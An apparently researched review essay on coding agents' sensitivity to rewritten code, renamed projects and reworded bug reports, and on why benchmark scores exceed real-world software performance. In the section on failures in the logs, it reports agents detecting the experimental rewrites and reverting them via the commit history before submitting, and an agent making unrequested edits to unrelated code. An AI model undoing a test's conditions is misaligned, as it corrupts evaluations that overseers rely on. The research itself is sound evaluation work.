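Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the code, which none of these experiments did. They used the 14 kinds of rewrite that they had checked against the test suites of three projects. Some alter existing code, for example by swapping the branches of an `if` statement, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or renaming a local variable. Others add code that does nothing. Two of these add decoys, which are unused strings or methods that contain words from the bug report.

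Suppose a bug report quotes the error message "duplicate entry". A rewritten project could then look like this:

```python
# Original
def check(self, key):
    if key in self.seen and self.strict:
        raise KeyError("duplicate entry")

# Rewritten
def check(self, key):
    if key in self.seen:
        if self.strict:
            raise KeyError("duplicate " + "entry")

# Added to an unrelated function
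    label = "duplicate entry"
```

The program behaves as before, but a text search for the message now finds the unrelated function and misses `check`.

Rewriting a whole project safely is harder than rewriting one short function. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is harmless with numbers but not with strings, and Python code rarely states which type a variable holds. Mahmud and colleagues made a rewrite only where they could establish that it was safe. They ran the test suites on each kind of rewrite separately, and reasoned that a combination of harmless rewrites would also be harmless.

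A program made each variant of a project by picking 3 of the 14 rewrites at random and applying each to a random share of the files. It always included the files that the real fix had changed, and it rewrote 70% of the suitable places in each chosen file. The rewrites typically targeted about 7% of a project's lines.

The experiment used 54 tasks, 28 from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, and four models: Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model worked in two scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold offers only a command line, while OpenCode adds tools for searching and editing and can hand parts of a job to sub-agents. Counting the two benchmarks separately gives 16 configurations. Each pair of model and scaffold attempted each task 20 times on the original project and once on each of 20 variants, for a total of 17,280 runs.

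### Why each variant got one run

The aim was to estimate the average over all possible variants, and running many variants once each does this better than running fewer variants several times. A single run gives a noisy but unbiased measurement of its variant. Repeating the run reduces only the noise from the agent, while a run on a fresh variant reduces that noise equally well and also lowers the risk of having drawn unusually easy or hard variants.

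Take a task where the agent solves half of the possible variants 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time. Its true average is 70%. With 20 runs to spend, the formula from Mahmud and colleagues gives these standard errors:

| Variants | Runs on each | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 14 |
| 1 | 20 | 22 |

However, when the agent fails on a particular variant, this design can't show whether the variant was hard or the run was unlucky. It measures the average effect well but is poorly suited to identifying which rewrite caused it.

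### Resolve rates and costs

Resolve rates fell in 13 of the 16 configurations and rose by less than a point in each of the other three. In six configurations, the 95% interval for the drop excluded zero. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such result on average. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows averages over the four models.

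| Benchmark | Scaffold | Resolve rate on original code | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | mini-SWE-agent | 89.05% | 1.34 |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenCode | 81.20% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 76.35% | 1.88 |
| SWE-bench Pro | OpenCode | 79.33% | 3.65 |

The overall average is about 2.2 points. In the third row, Opus accounts for nearly all of the drop, and the other three models lost about 0.3 points on average.

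Three of the 26 Pro tasks produced about two thirds of Opus's 6.7-point drop. It lost between 35 and 50 points on each of these, and a little over 2 points on average on the other 23. Picking out the three worst results afterwards exaggerates the contrast, since some of them will have been unlucky. Solve rates rose on some tasks after the rewrites, including one from the plotting library seaborn on which MiniMax in OpenCode gained 55 points. The intervals cover only the variation between runs on these 54 tasks, so a different selection of tasks could give a noticeably different average.

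The tasks were also limited to those Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once. This selection did not cause the drops, because the baseline came from 20 new runs. But it excluded the hardest tasks, so the results don't cover them.

Mahmud and colleagues emphasise that no ranking of the models by robustness held across both scaffolds and both benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost the least in mini-SWE-agent (0.2 points) and the most in OpenCode (5.5 points), while MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode. They call this a "jagged frontier" and conclude that robustness is a property of the combination of model, scaffold and project. Given the number of runs, the margin of error on each drop is probably about 3 points, so much of the reshuffling could be noise, though this is less likely for Qwen's change than for MiniMax's. In the ranking by resolve rate, which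 is what a leaderboard shows, the only change was that two models that had started 0.2 points apart swapped places.

Costs rose more consistently than failures. Among successful runs on SWE-bench Verified, the rewrites raised the cost of every configuration by 4.0 to 22.9%. On SWE-bench Pro, costs rose by 8.8 to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly at all in mini-SWE-agent. The number of steps never grew by more than 9.9%, so most of the extra cost came from processing more text per step. Some of this increase would occur even if the rewrites didn't confuse the agent, because they make files longer and every line the agent reads adds to the cost.

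Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, found a similar pattern with clean and messy versions of six projects. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones. On the clean code, it read about 7% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the tool that defined "clean" in the study, but the pass rates do not support the company's commercial interest in clean code.

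### Failures and reversals in the logs

Mahmud and colleagues read the logs of 20 runs, which they chose mostly because something unusual had happened. The logs therefore illustrate how rewrites can cause trouble but can't be used to estimate how often. In one run, Opus searched the Open Library project for a keyword from the bug report and got a list full of decoy strings. In another, Kimi saw a test fail near a string that a rewrite had split in two, blamed the split rather than its own edit, and submitted a wrong patch. MiniMax avoided the rewritten core files of the browser qutebrowser and looked for information elsewhere, which took longer. Opus made unneeded repairs to rewritten code that had nothing to do with the bug, and each extra edit risked breaking something.

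Some of the trouble had other causes. Three models got stuck in a loop on a NodeBB task because its description required a change that would break an existing test but also ruled out changing the tests.

Several agents detected tampering in the code. In one run, MiniMax looked through the project's history, found the rewrites in the latest commit and undid them before submitting its patch. Mahmud and colleagues had seen agents do this often when a variant contained many decoys, so they limited each decoy rewrite to five keywords and each keyword to ten files.

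Such reversals probably make the measured drop too small, since the experiment counts a run on restored code as a run on rewritten code. If agents undid the rewrites in one run in ten and then did as well as on the original code, a measured drop of 6.7 points would mean a drop of about 7.4 in the remaining runs. The paper doesn't report how often this happened. In an ordinary project with confusing code, there is no recent commit to undo. The limit on decoys also reduces the drop by making the variants milder.

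Mahmud and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, because someone who chose rewrites by watching the agent fail could do more damage. This is right for a deliberate attack, but ordinary messy code might do less harm, since it has no decoys made from the words of the bug report.

### Renaming a whole project

The renaming in this experiment was very mild. It kept the names of all functions, classes and parameters, and of most local variables that the code passed to a function or used to access an attribute. Each variant used 3 of the 14 rewrites, so only about one in five included any renaming.

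In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen and colleagues went much further and renamed files, modules, classes and functions throughout each project. The renaming was consistent, so if `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, "Query" became "Ledger" in other names too. The agent saw only the new names, even in the bug report, and a translator converted its commands back before they ran. The table gives the change in resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points.

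| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report reworded | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Names changed throughout | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Definitions reordered | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Code near the fix rewritten | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

A fourth model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, lost 14.4 points from all four changes together, but only on 300 tasks that Chen and colleagues had picked because they showed the strongest signs of leakage.

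Renaming did the most harm, though the comparison is uneven because the renaming covered the entire project, while the reordering and rewriting touched only the files or passages involved in the fix. The agents could still search for the names in the bug report, because the researchers had changed them there too, but the names were no longer familiar. In one Django task, the agent originally went almost straight to the right file. With the new names, it had to explore the project first and needed 217 actions instead of 37 to arrive at the same patch. For the two models whose actions the researchers categorised, more than 80% of the additional actions were spent finding and reading code or trying things out, and the rest were spent editing and testing.

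The lack of any drop on newer tasks supports the same conclusion. The translator could also be a cause, since any mistake in converting a command would count against the agent.

### Rewording the bug report

Rewording alone lowered these agents' scores by 0 to 2 points. Scores fell further when the new wording also left out information. *Saving SWE-Bench* (Garg, Steenhoek and Huang, 2025) rewrote benchmark issues as the kind of request developers type to a coding assistant. According to *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026), this rewriting changed several properties of the text at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any drop.

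Kim and colleagues separated the style of a request from its content. They examined 718 real requests to coding agents and found that 88% stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and Pro contained so little. They then rewrote 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests and ran seven models on both versions in mini-SWE-agent, three times each. Every model scored lower on the realistic versions, by 4.0 to 8.0 points (6.4 on average). Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on new features.

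For four of the models, they also removed information step by step. These are the average resolve rates on the 192 bug fixes:

| What the request contains | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Original bug report | 56.3% |
| Same information in a casual style | 56.2% |
| The problem and the desired behaviour | 54.4% |
| The problem only | 46.4% |

A casual style made no difference. Leaving out the steps to reproduce the bug and the details of the user's system made little difference, but leaving out what the program should do instead lowered the score by 8 points. That omission removes content, and a human programmer without it might also guess wrong. The casual versions kept all error messages, file paths and pieces of code, so the agents could search for the same words as before. The experiment therefore shows that agents tolerate informal language, but it does not test how much they depend on keywords.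 It also leaves out the strongest models of 2026.

Agents can recover some missing content by asking the user for it. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o shortened the bug reports and played a user who knew the full version. When instructed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its score with the full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. Without that instruction, the models mostly didn't ask before starting work.

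### What random rewrites leave untested

Donor names made models pick the wrong description of a function about a quarter of the time. The agent experiments give no reason to expect losses of that size on real bug reports. Single-answer tests can show that a model relies on a cue, but they poorly predict how many more tasks an agent will fail.

It is too early to attribute the agents' results to their ability to check their work. The agent experiments used newer models than most of the renaming tests did, and none of them gave functions misleading names. Lin and colleagues found little benefit from running code, but they tested only original projects, where familiar names may have made checking unnecessary. DeepSeek-v4-Flash, which often ran small pieces of code to explore the renamed projects, lost less than GPT-5.4-mini, which rarely did, but the two models differ in many other ways. None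 of these studies both rewrote the projects and banned execution, which would show whether checking protects an agent.

Small random edits also do not reflect how programmers reorganise code. Zhu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis*, collected common kinds of change from real project histories, such as moving repeated lines into a shared function. They applied these changes to programs with known security flaws, without targeting the flaws. The agent had to find a flaw and write an input that triggered it. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 63.3% of the time on the original code, 49.7% after artificial rewrites of the usual kind and 36.8% after the natural ones.

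Telling the agent which change had been made recovered 25.9 points on the artificial rewrites but only 3.5 on the natural ones. This suggests that an agent can often ignore a pointless `not not` once told about it, but has no obvious way to undo a sensible reorganisation. Searching for an unknown flaw also differs from fixing a described bug, because no report supplies words to search for. Some of the reorganised code may be harder for anyone to follow. In one example from a networking library, the rewrite moved two neighbouring calls into separate files, and the agent never connected them.

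## Benchmark scores compared with real software work

Coding agents' scores fell by about 2 points on average when Mahmud and colleagues rewrote the projects the agents were working on. The gap between benchmark scores and measures of realistic work is often ten times as large as that drop. Reliance on surface cues could explain some of the gap, but so could at least four other factors, and each needs its own kind of comparison.

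| Possible cause | Why real work would go worse | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked tasks | A model cannot recall or look up the fix for a new or private bug | Older and newer tasks from the same projects |
| Reliance on surface cues | Names, layout and wording differ from what the model knows | The same task before and after a rewrite that preserves its meaning |
| Vaguer requirements | People leave out details that a benchmark's authors wrote down | The same task with a short and a complete description |
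| Larger codebases and changes | There is more to read and more to get wrong | Tasks that differ only in size |
| Graders that check tests but not quality | A reviewer may reject a patch that works | The same patches, judged by tests and by people |

A comparison isolates a cause only if everything else stays the same. This is hard to arrange because realistic work usually differs from a benchmark in all five ways at once.

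### Private code

SWE-bench Pro has a public set of tasks and a set of 276 tasks from startups' private code. Deng and colleagues published scores on both sets for the two leading models of September 2025. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps two leaderboards for it, and by autumn 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was at the top of both.

| Model | Public tasks | Commercial tasks | Points lost | Relative loss | Odds multiplied by |
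|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 22% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 23.1% | 14.9% | 8.2 | 35% | 0.58 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 16% | 0.66 |

Muse Spark lost the most points but the smallest share of its score, so whether the newer model looks more or less robust again depends on the measure. The public scores from the two years are also not comparable. Verdent's *What Is SWE-Bench Pro* attributes part of the rise from about 23% to 61% to a fivefold increase in the limit on the length of each run.

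If the tasks were independent, the 95% interval for GPT-5's loss would be about 3 to 13 points, and the interval for Opus 4.1's would barely include zero. But the tasks are clustered in 11 public and 18 commercial projects. Deng and colleagues found that in some projects every model resolved fewer than 10% of the tasks, while in others some models resolved more than half. A different group of startups could therefore have produced a noticeably different gap.

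It is also unclear whether leaks explain the gap. Deng and colleagues took the public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL because they expected AI companies to leave that code out of their training data. Memorised solutions could explain all of the loss on commercial code if the companies trained on the public code anyway, but none of the loss if they left it out.

An agent may also find a public fix during the test. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the original setup gave the agent access to each project's full commit history. The Center's corrected version hides the history and blocks access to GitHub. Blocking GitHub matters mainly for public projects, since an agent can't look up a startup's private fix there.

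Real-SWE uses only private code, taken from production software that Specific Labs licensed from other businesses (*Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). Each of eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted ten tasks eight times. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code did best, resolving the task in 31 of its 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex came second with 27.

In one task, a billing service issues every invoice without tax. Some customers set their own tax rate, some need a rate from an outside tax service, and some are exempt. The agent has to work out which rule applies to each customer, keep issuing invoices when the tax service rejects an address, and report each settled sale to the tax service. The instructions are one paragraph long. Specific Labs calls its prompts slightly underspecified, but requires that if the tests check something the prompt leaves out, the agent can find it in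 the code or the surrounding tools.

Ten tasks is a very small sample. If an agent always solved some tasks and never solved the others, its 80 runs would amount to ten observations, and the margin of error on 38.8% would be about 30 percentage points. If every run were independent, it would be about 11 points. The true margin is between the two, so the difference between first and second place means little. Specific Labs also has a commercial interest in the result, because the private code it has invested in licensing becomes more valuable if AI companies believe that public benchmarks miss something.

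Real-SWE has no matching set of public tasks, so its scores cannot separate the effect of private code from the effects of short instructions, unfamiliar business rules or general difficulty. The size of the gap between Real-SWE and other benchmarks also depends on which benchmark is used for comparison. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), published by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, lists scores for five of the models tested on Real-SWE.

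| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE 1.1 | Terminal-Bench 4 | Real-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 91.4% | 67.4% | 55.8% | 38.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.9% | 74.1% | 57.9% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 88.4% | 67.5% | 20.3% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 88.3% | 68.5% | 21.5% | 18.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.8% | 72.7% | 37.3% | 16.2% |

The gap between benchmark scores and real software work depends on the benchmark used for comparison, and an easier benchmark gives a larger gap. Fable 5.1 scored 53 points lower on Real-SWE than on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but only 17 points lower than on Terminal-Bench 4. Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher on Real-SWE than on Terminal-Bench 4, whose prompts can even explain how the hidden tests work. A benchmark can evidently be as hard as private company code without having vague prompts.

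The choice of tasks matters just as much. *VibeSWEBench* builds separate tasks from real sessions in which an agent failed a developer, and keeps the developer's written corrections. The best of four agents, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 20.87% of the tasks. It completed 36.11% of the bug repairs but only 2.56% of the tasks to build something new. Because an agent had already failed at every task, these figures are bound to be lower than the success rate on everyday work.

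### Whether maintainers would accept the patch

METR's study of SWE-bench Verified compared maintainers' reviews with test results for the same patches, so only the method of grading differed. This also protects the comparison from most of the faults that led OpenAI to drop the benchmark, since any memorised patches were graded both ways too.

Five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, attempted 95 tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. The projects' maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub without being told who or what had written them. METR asked them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

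To measure how inconsistent reviewers are, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%.

The adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. These figures imply that about 58% of all the patches passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23% of all the patches, or 33% after the adjustment. The adjustment is fair if reviewers reject acceptable patches from models and from people equally often. It could understate the models' acceptance rate if some maintainers recognised the human patches, which were already part of their projects.

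The maintainers rejected some patches for untidy code and others because they broke something else or failed to fix the bug, although all of them had passed the tests. They accepted only slightly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the newer model's failures were due to code quality, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests.

Reliance on surface cues may help to explain why a patch had the defect a maintainer found, though it cannot explain why two judges disagree about the same patch. For example, an agent might break another module because it relied on a function's name. Even some complaints about quality could have a related cause, if the agent followed general Python habits when the project's own code required something else. METR recorded the kind of defect but not why the model introduced it.

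METR does not regard the 24-point gap as a fixed limit on what the models can do. The models had a single attempt, while human contributors normally revise a patch after the first review, and better prompting might prevent many of the complaints. The reference patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the result may not carry over to larger changes.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5, which is weak evidence that the gap was widening. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. None of the models is newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

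### Grading for quality from the start

Cognition's benchmark FrontierCode scores patches against criteria that come from the projects' maintainers. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) present it in *Introducing FrontierCode* as the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge a change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the criteria cover a patch's behaviour, its side effects on other code, its style and its fit with the project's conventions.

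Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced the second version in October. More than 20 developers worked on it, each spending over 40 hours per task. A patch scores zero if it fails any of the blocking criteria. Otherwise, it receives a weighted score. The table shows five of the eight models for which Cognition compares the two versions.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Difference (points) |
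|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, the highest in its comparison. A patch that failed any blocking criterion scored nothing, and no patch could score above 100%. If all tasks count equally, at least 49.1% of the model's patches must therefore have cleared every blocking criterion. The score does not mean that exactly 49.1% were fit to merge.

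Too many things changed between the two versions to tell how much each contributed to the drop. Version 2.0 draws on 55% more projects, has 43% more blocking criteria, and uses codebases that are 25% larger. Its reference solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, its term for requirements that an agent should infer from the prompt and the code. For example, if the prompt describes a bug in one part of the program, the agent should notice the same bug in a neighbouring part.

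Surface cues might affect how thoroughly an agent fixes a bug. If the bug appears in two places, an agent that searches for the prompt's words and stops at the first match would miss the second. But an agent might also find both and fix only one because nobody had mentioned the other. Both failures score zero, so the score can't distinguish between them.

Cognition builds models as well as grading them, which is a reason for caution, but its own model, SWE-2, fell from third to sixth among the eight on the new version. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on the old version and 6.2 on the new one. The extra training therefore seems to have taught SWE-2 something that carried over to harder tasks.

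The maintainers' standard can also be stricter than what their own projects accept. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because Cognition's checks found edge cases that the original developers had missed. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of merged human patches, so people would presumably not score 100% on FrontierCode either.

The effect of task size is the hardest to isolate, because making a task larger also changes it in other ways. *CrossSWE* (2026) tests agents on tasks that they can solve only by changing several connected repositories together, and it checks that each task needs all of those changes. These tasks are larger, but they also require coordination between repositories, so a low score would not show the effect of size alone.

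### When every requirement has to be met

Strict grading can produce a large gap even if the model is equally good at every part of the work and no surface cue misleads it. Suppose that an agent meets any given requirement 90% of the time. On a benchmark with one requirement per task, it scores 90%. On a job with ten independent requirements, all of which it has to meet, it succeeds with probability

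$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$$

The score has fallen by 55 points, though the agent's ability has not changed. The same arithmetic magnifies small improvements. An agent that met each requirement 95% of the time would complete 60% of the jobs, and one at 99% would complete 90%.

Strict grading also makes any harm from surface cues larger on whole jobs than in tests of single requirements. If confusing names lowered the success rate on each requirement from 90% to 88%, the share of completed jobs would fall from 35% to 28%, assuming each job has ten independent requirements.

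The assumption that failures are independent matters a great deal. An agent that meets 90% of the requirements would complete 90% of the jobs and fail the others badly if its failures always occurred together, but it would complete none if each job had exactly one failure.

*SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) shows such a gap in simulated office work. It places agents in an invented software company with 26 colleagues and gives them 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. The agent starts with a short handover note and has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions between them, and write the code. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests that failed before the change and should pass after it, but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

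The assignments in Cornelißen's *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (2026) are large. The average reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines across 60 files, and the time limit is eight hours. On average, six colleagues hold parts of the requirements. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | Tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
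| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

In one experiment, Lei and colleagues isolated the effect of missing requirements by giving GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start, without changing the assignments, code or tests. Both models' test pass rates rose by about 16 points, which for GPT-6 Astra was over two fifths of the 37 points it had been missing. But neither model completed any additional assignments.

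Independent failures would not produce this result. If failures were independent, passing 63% of tests and completing 8% of assignments would imply five or six requirements per assignment, and raising the pass rate to 79% should have raised completions to about 27%. The extra information must have fixed problems in assignments that also had other problems. The few assignments that the agents completed were probably small or easy enough not to need the extra information.

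Many of the remaining failures were coding errors. Cornelißen reports that, of Claude Opus 5.5's failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% involved one that the model had information about but had not implemented correctly. Of the 826 requirements Opus declared finished, 255 failed their tests. Other failures came from a lack of persistence. Opus never followed up in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait for an answer, and in 49 runs it stopped with work still to do.

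None of these failures obviously involves a surface cue, though the researchers did not look for one. A model that implements a known requirement wrongly may have misread a name in the code, or it may have lost track of one detail among 60 files. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the colleagues, and human colleagues might answer more or less helpfully. GPT-6 Astra sorted the agents' behaviour into categories, so the breakdown of causes is less certain than the test results.

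### Trials with working developers

Field experiments measure real work directly, but they test a person using an AI tool, not an agent on its own. The best known is METR's 2025 trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

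The slowdown surprised METR and other experts because the leading models of the time could complete 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks unaided. METR now finds it slightly less surprising, because a patch that passes the tests may still not satisfy a maintainer. A developer who has to repair such a patch may save no time.

METR's first trial is now mostly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (METR, February 2026) reports on a second trial with newer tools. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero.

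The biggest change was that developers had become less willing to work without AI. Some declined to take part for that reason, and others held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The missing developers and tasks are probably those that AI helps most, so the estimates are likely too low. METR considered the data too unreliable to determine the size of the benefit and began redesigning the experiment.

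Random assignment isolates the effect of having AI available, which none of the benchmarks can do, but it can't show how much each cause contributed to that effect. A task might be slow because the request was vague, the codebase was large, review took a long time, or the model relied on a misleading name in the code.

Netzwoche's *Harvard-Studie stellt Produktivitätsversprechen von KI infrage* (2026) reports that, in a Harvard study with data from 718 companies, AI agents delivered more code but not automatically more finished software, because checking the code became the bottleneck. That could happen even if the agents' code were good, since people would still have to read it.

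### The share that surface cues explain

None of these studies measured how much surface cues contribute to the gaps. The private-code benchmarks, the merge reviews, SWE-CoWork and the developer trials did not include a test that changed only the names, layout or wording, so surface cues may still contribute.

Scores on SWE-bench Verified were 24 points lower when maintainers judged the work instead of tests. In SWE-CoWork, the share of tests passed fell by about 16 points when agents had to collect their own requirements. In the experiments on rewritten repositories, random rewrites lowered scores by about 2 points, and renaming a whole project lowered them by 6 to 7. These figures come from different models, tasks and scores, so they cannot be added up or expressed as shares of one total. They do suggest that surface cues are not the largest cause of the gap where benchmarks and real work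 differ mainly in tests or requirements.

Surface cues could matter most in private code. Agents score 5 to 10 points lower on SWE-bench Pro's commercial tasks than on its public ones, which is close to the loss from changing the names throughout a project. Unfamiliar names may be the main reason agents find private code harder. But renaming also disrupts memorised solutions, and the lower commercial scores could be explained equally well by public tasks leaking into training data or by commercial projects being harder.

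A renaming experiment could help to settle whether unfamiliar names cause the loss on private code. Researchers could take a private project, replace its in-house vocabulary with the names popular open-source projects use for the same things, and run the same agents on both versions. If unfamiliar names are the cause, the agents should regain most of the lost performance on the renamed version.

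## The dispute over whether scale is enough

Miceli-Barone and colleagues ended their 2023 paper on swapped function names by claiming that scaling alone will not give language models in general an abstract understanding of what they process. Researchers still disagree about this. Some think that current models generalise worse than people and that making them larger will not fix it. Others point to measures of progress that keep improving. A third group credits much of that progress to what happens after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Few of these researchers discuss variable names, but their views imply different predictions about surface cues.

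### The case against relying on scale

Miceli-Barone and colleagues thought models depend on "weak, unstable, mostly lexical correlations", which made them unsuitable for tasks that deviate statistically from their training data. They thought swapped names mattered in practice because some popular libraries redefine built-in functions. If they were right, larger models trained in the same way will keep failing when a valid program breaks a common convention.

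Later results count against the claim about unsuitability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost as well after researchers rewrote programs and added false comments, and OpenAI's recent models have produced new results in mathematics, which they could not have copied from their training data. The claim about scaling is harder to judge because the newer models also had long training in reasoning, which the 2023 models lacked, so their success doesn't show that size helped. Even the 2023 results were mixed, since the larger of Anthropic's two chat models chose the correct program more often than the smaller one.

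Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, argued more broadly in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours but is still a worse programmer than a talented student who practised for 100. One of his examples was a coding assistant that fixes one bug but introduces another, then brings back the first when told about the second. Sutskever doubted that making models a hundred times larger would transform them, and expected the current approach to keep producing gains for a while and then stall.

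Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had told Patel two months earlier that nothing in the usual training method makes a model generalise well. Training finds a solution to the problems the model has seen, he said, and whether that solution carries over to other problems depends largely on luck or the researchers' work. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake those that learn mainly from human text.

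Neither of them set a date, so a single year cannot prove them wrong. But progress had not stalled by November 2026, and pretraining, which Sutskever thought was nearing its limits, had sped up. There is more support for the claim that models generalise worse than people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But these tasks depend on judgement, and a model could do badly at them without relying on surface cues.

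### Longer tasks and falling loss

The best-known evidence that progress continues is METR's time horizon. METR has skilled people complete a set of mostly software-related tasks and records how long each one takes. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. The usual calculation assumes that a model with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability

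$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a program can check.

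The trend is more reliable than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the doubling time.

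A constant doubling time also does not mean a constant gain in ability. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks were barely easier for AI than 30-minute tasks. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early growth look less impressive, but it does not affect the recent growth, because the best models had already reached about an hour by March 2025.

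Even people who believe in the trend have found it hard to forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. Cotra (2026) then called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but it had switched to harder tasks by then, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

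Critics object that time horizons measured on benchmarks exaggerate what models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's, and Naam argues that the difference is growing. The comparison does not use METR's direct measurements, and employees may give better models harder jobs. Even with these limitations, the comparison shows that the METR trend is a poor guide to the size of the generalisation gap.

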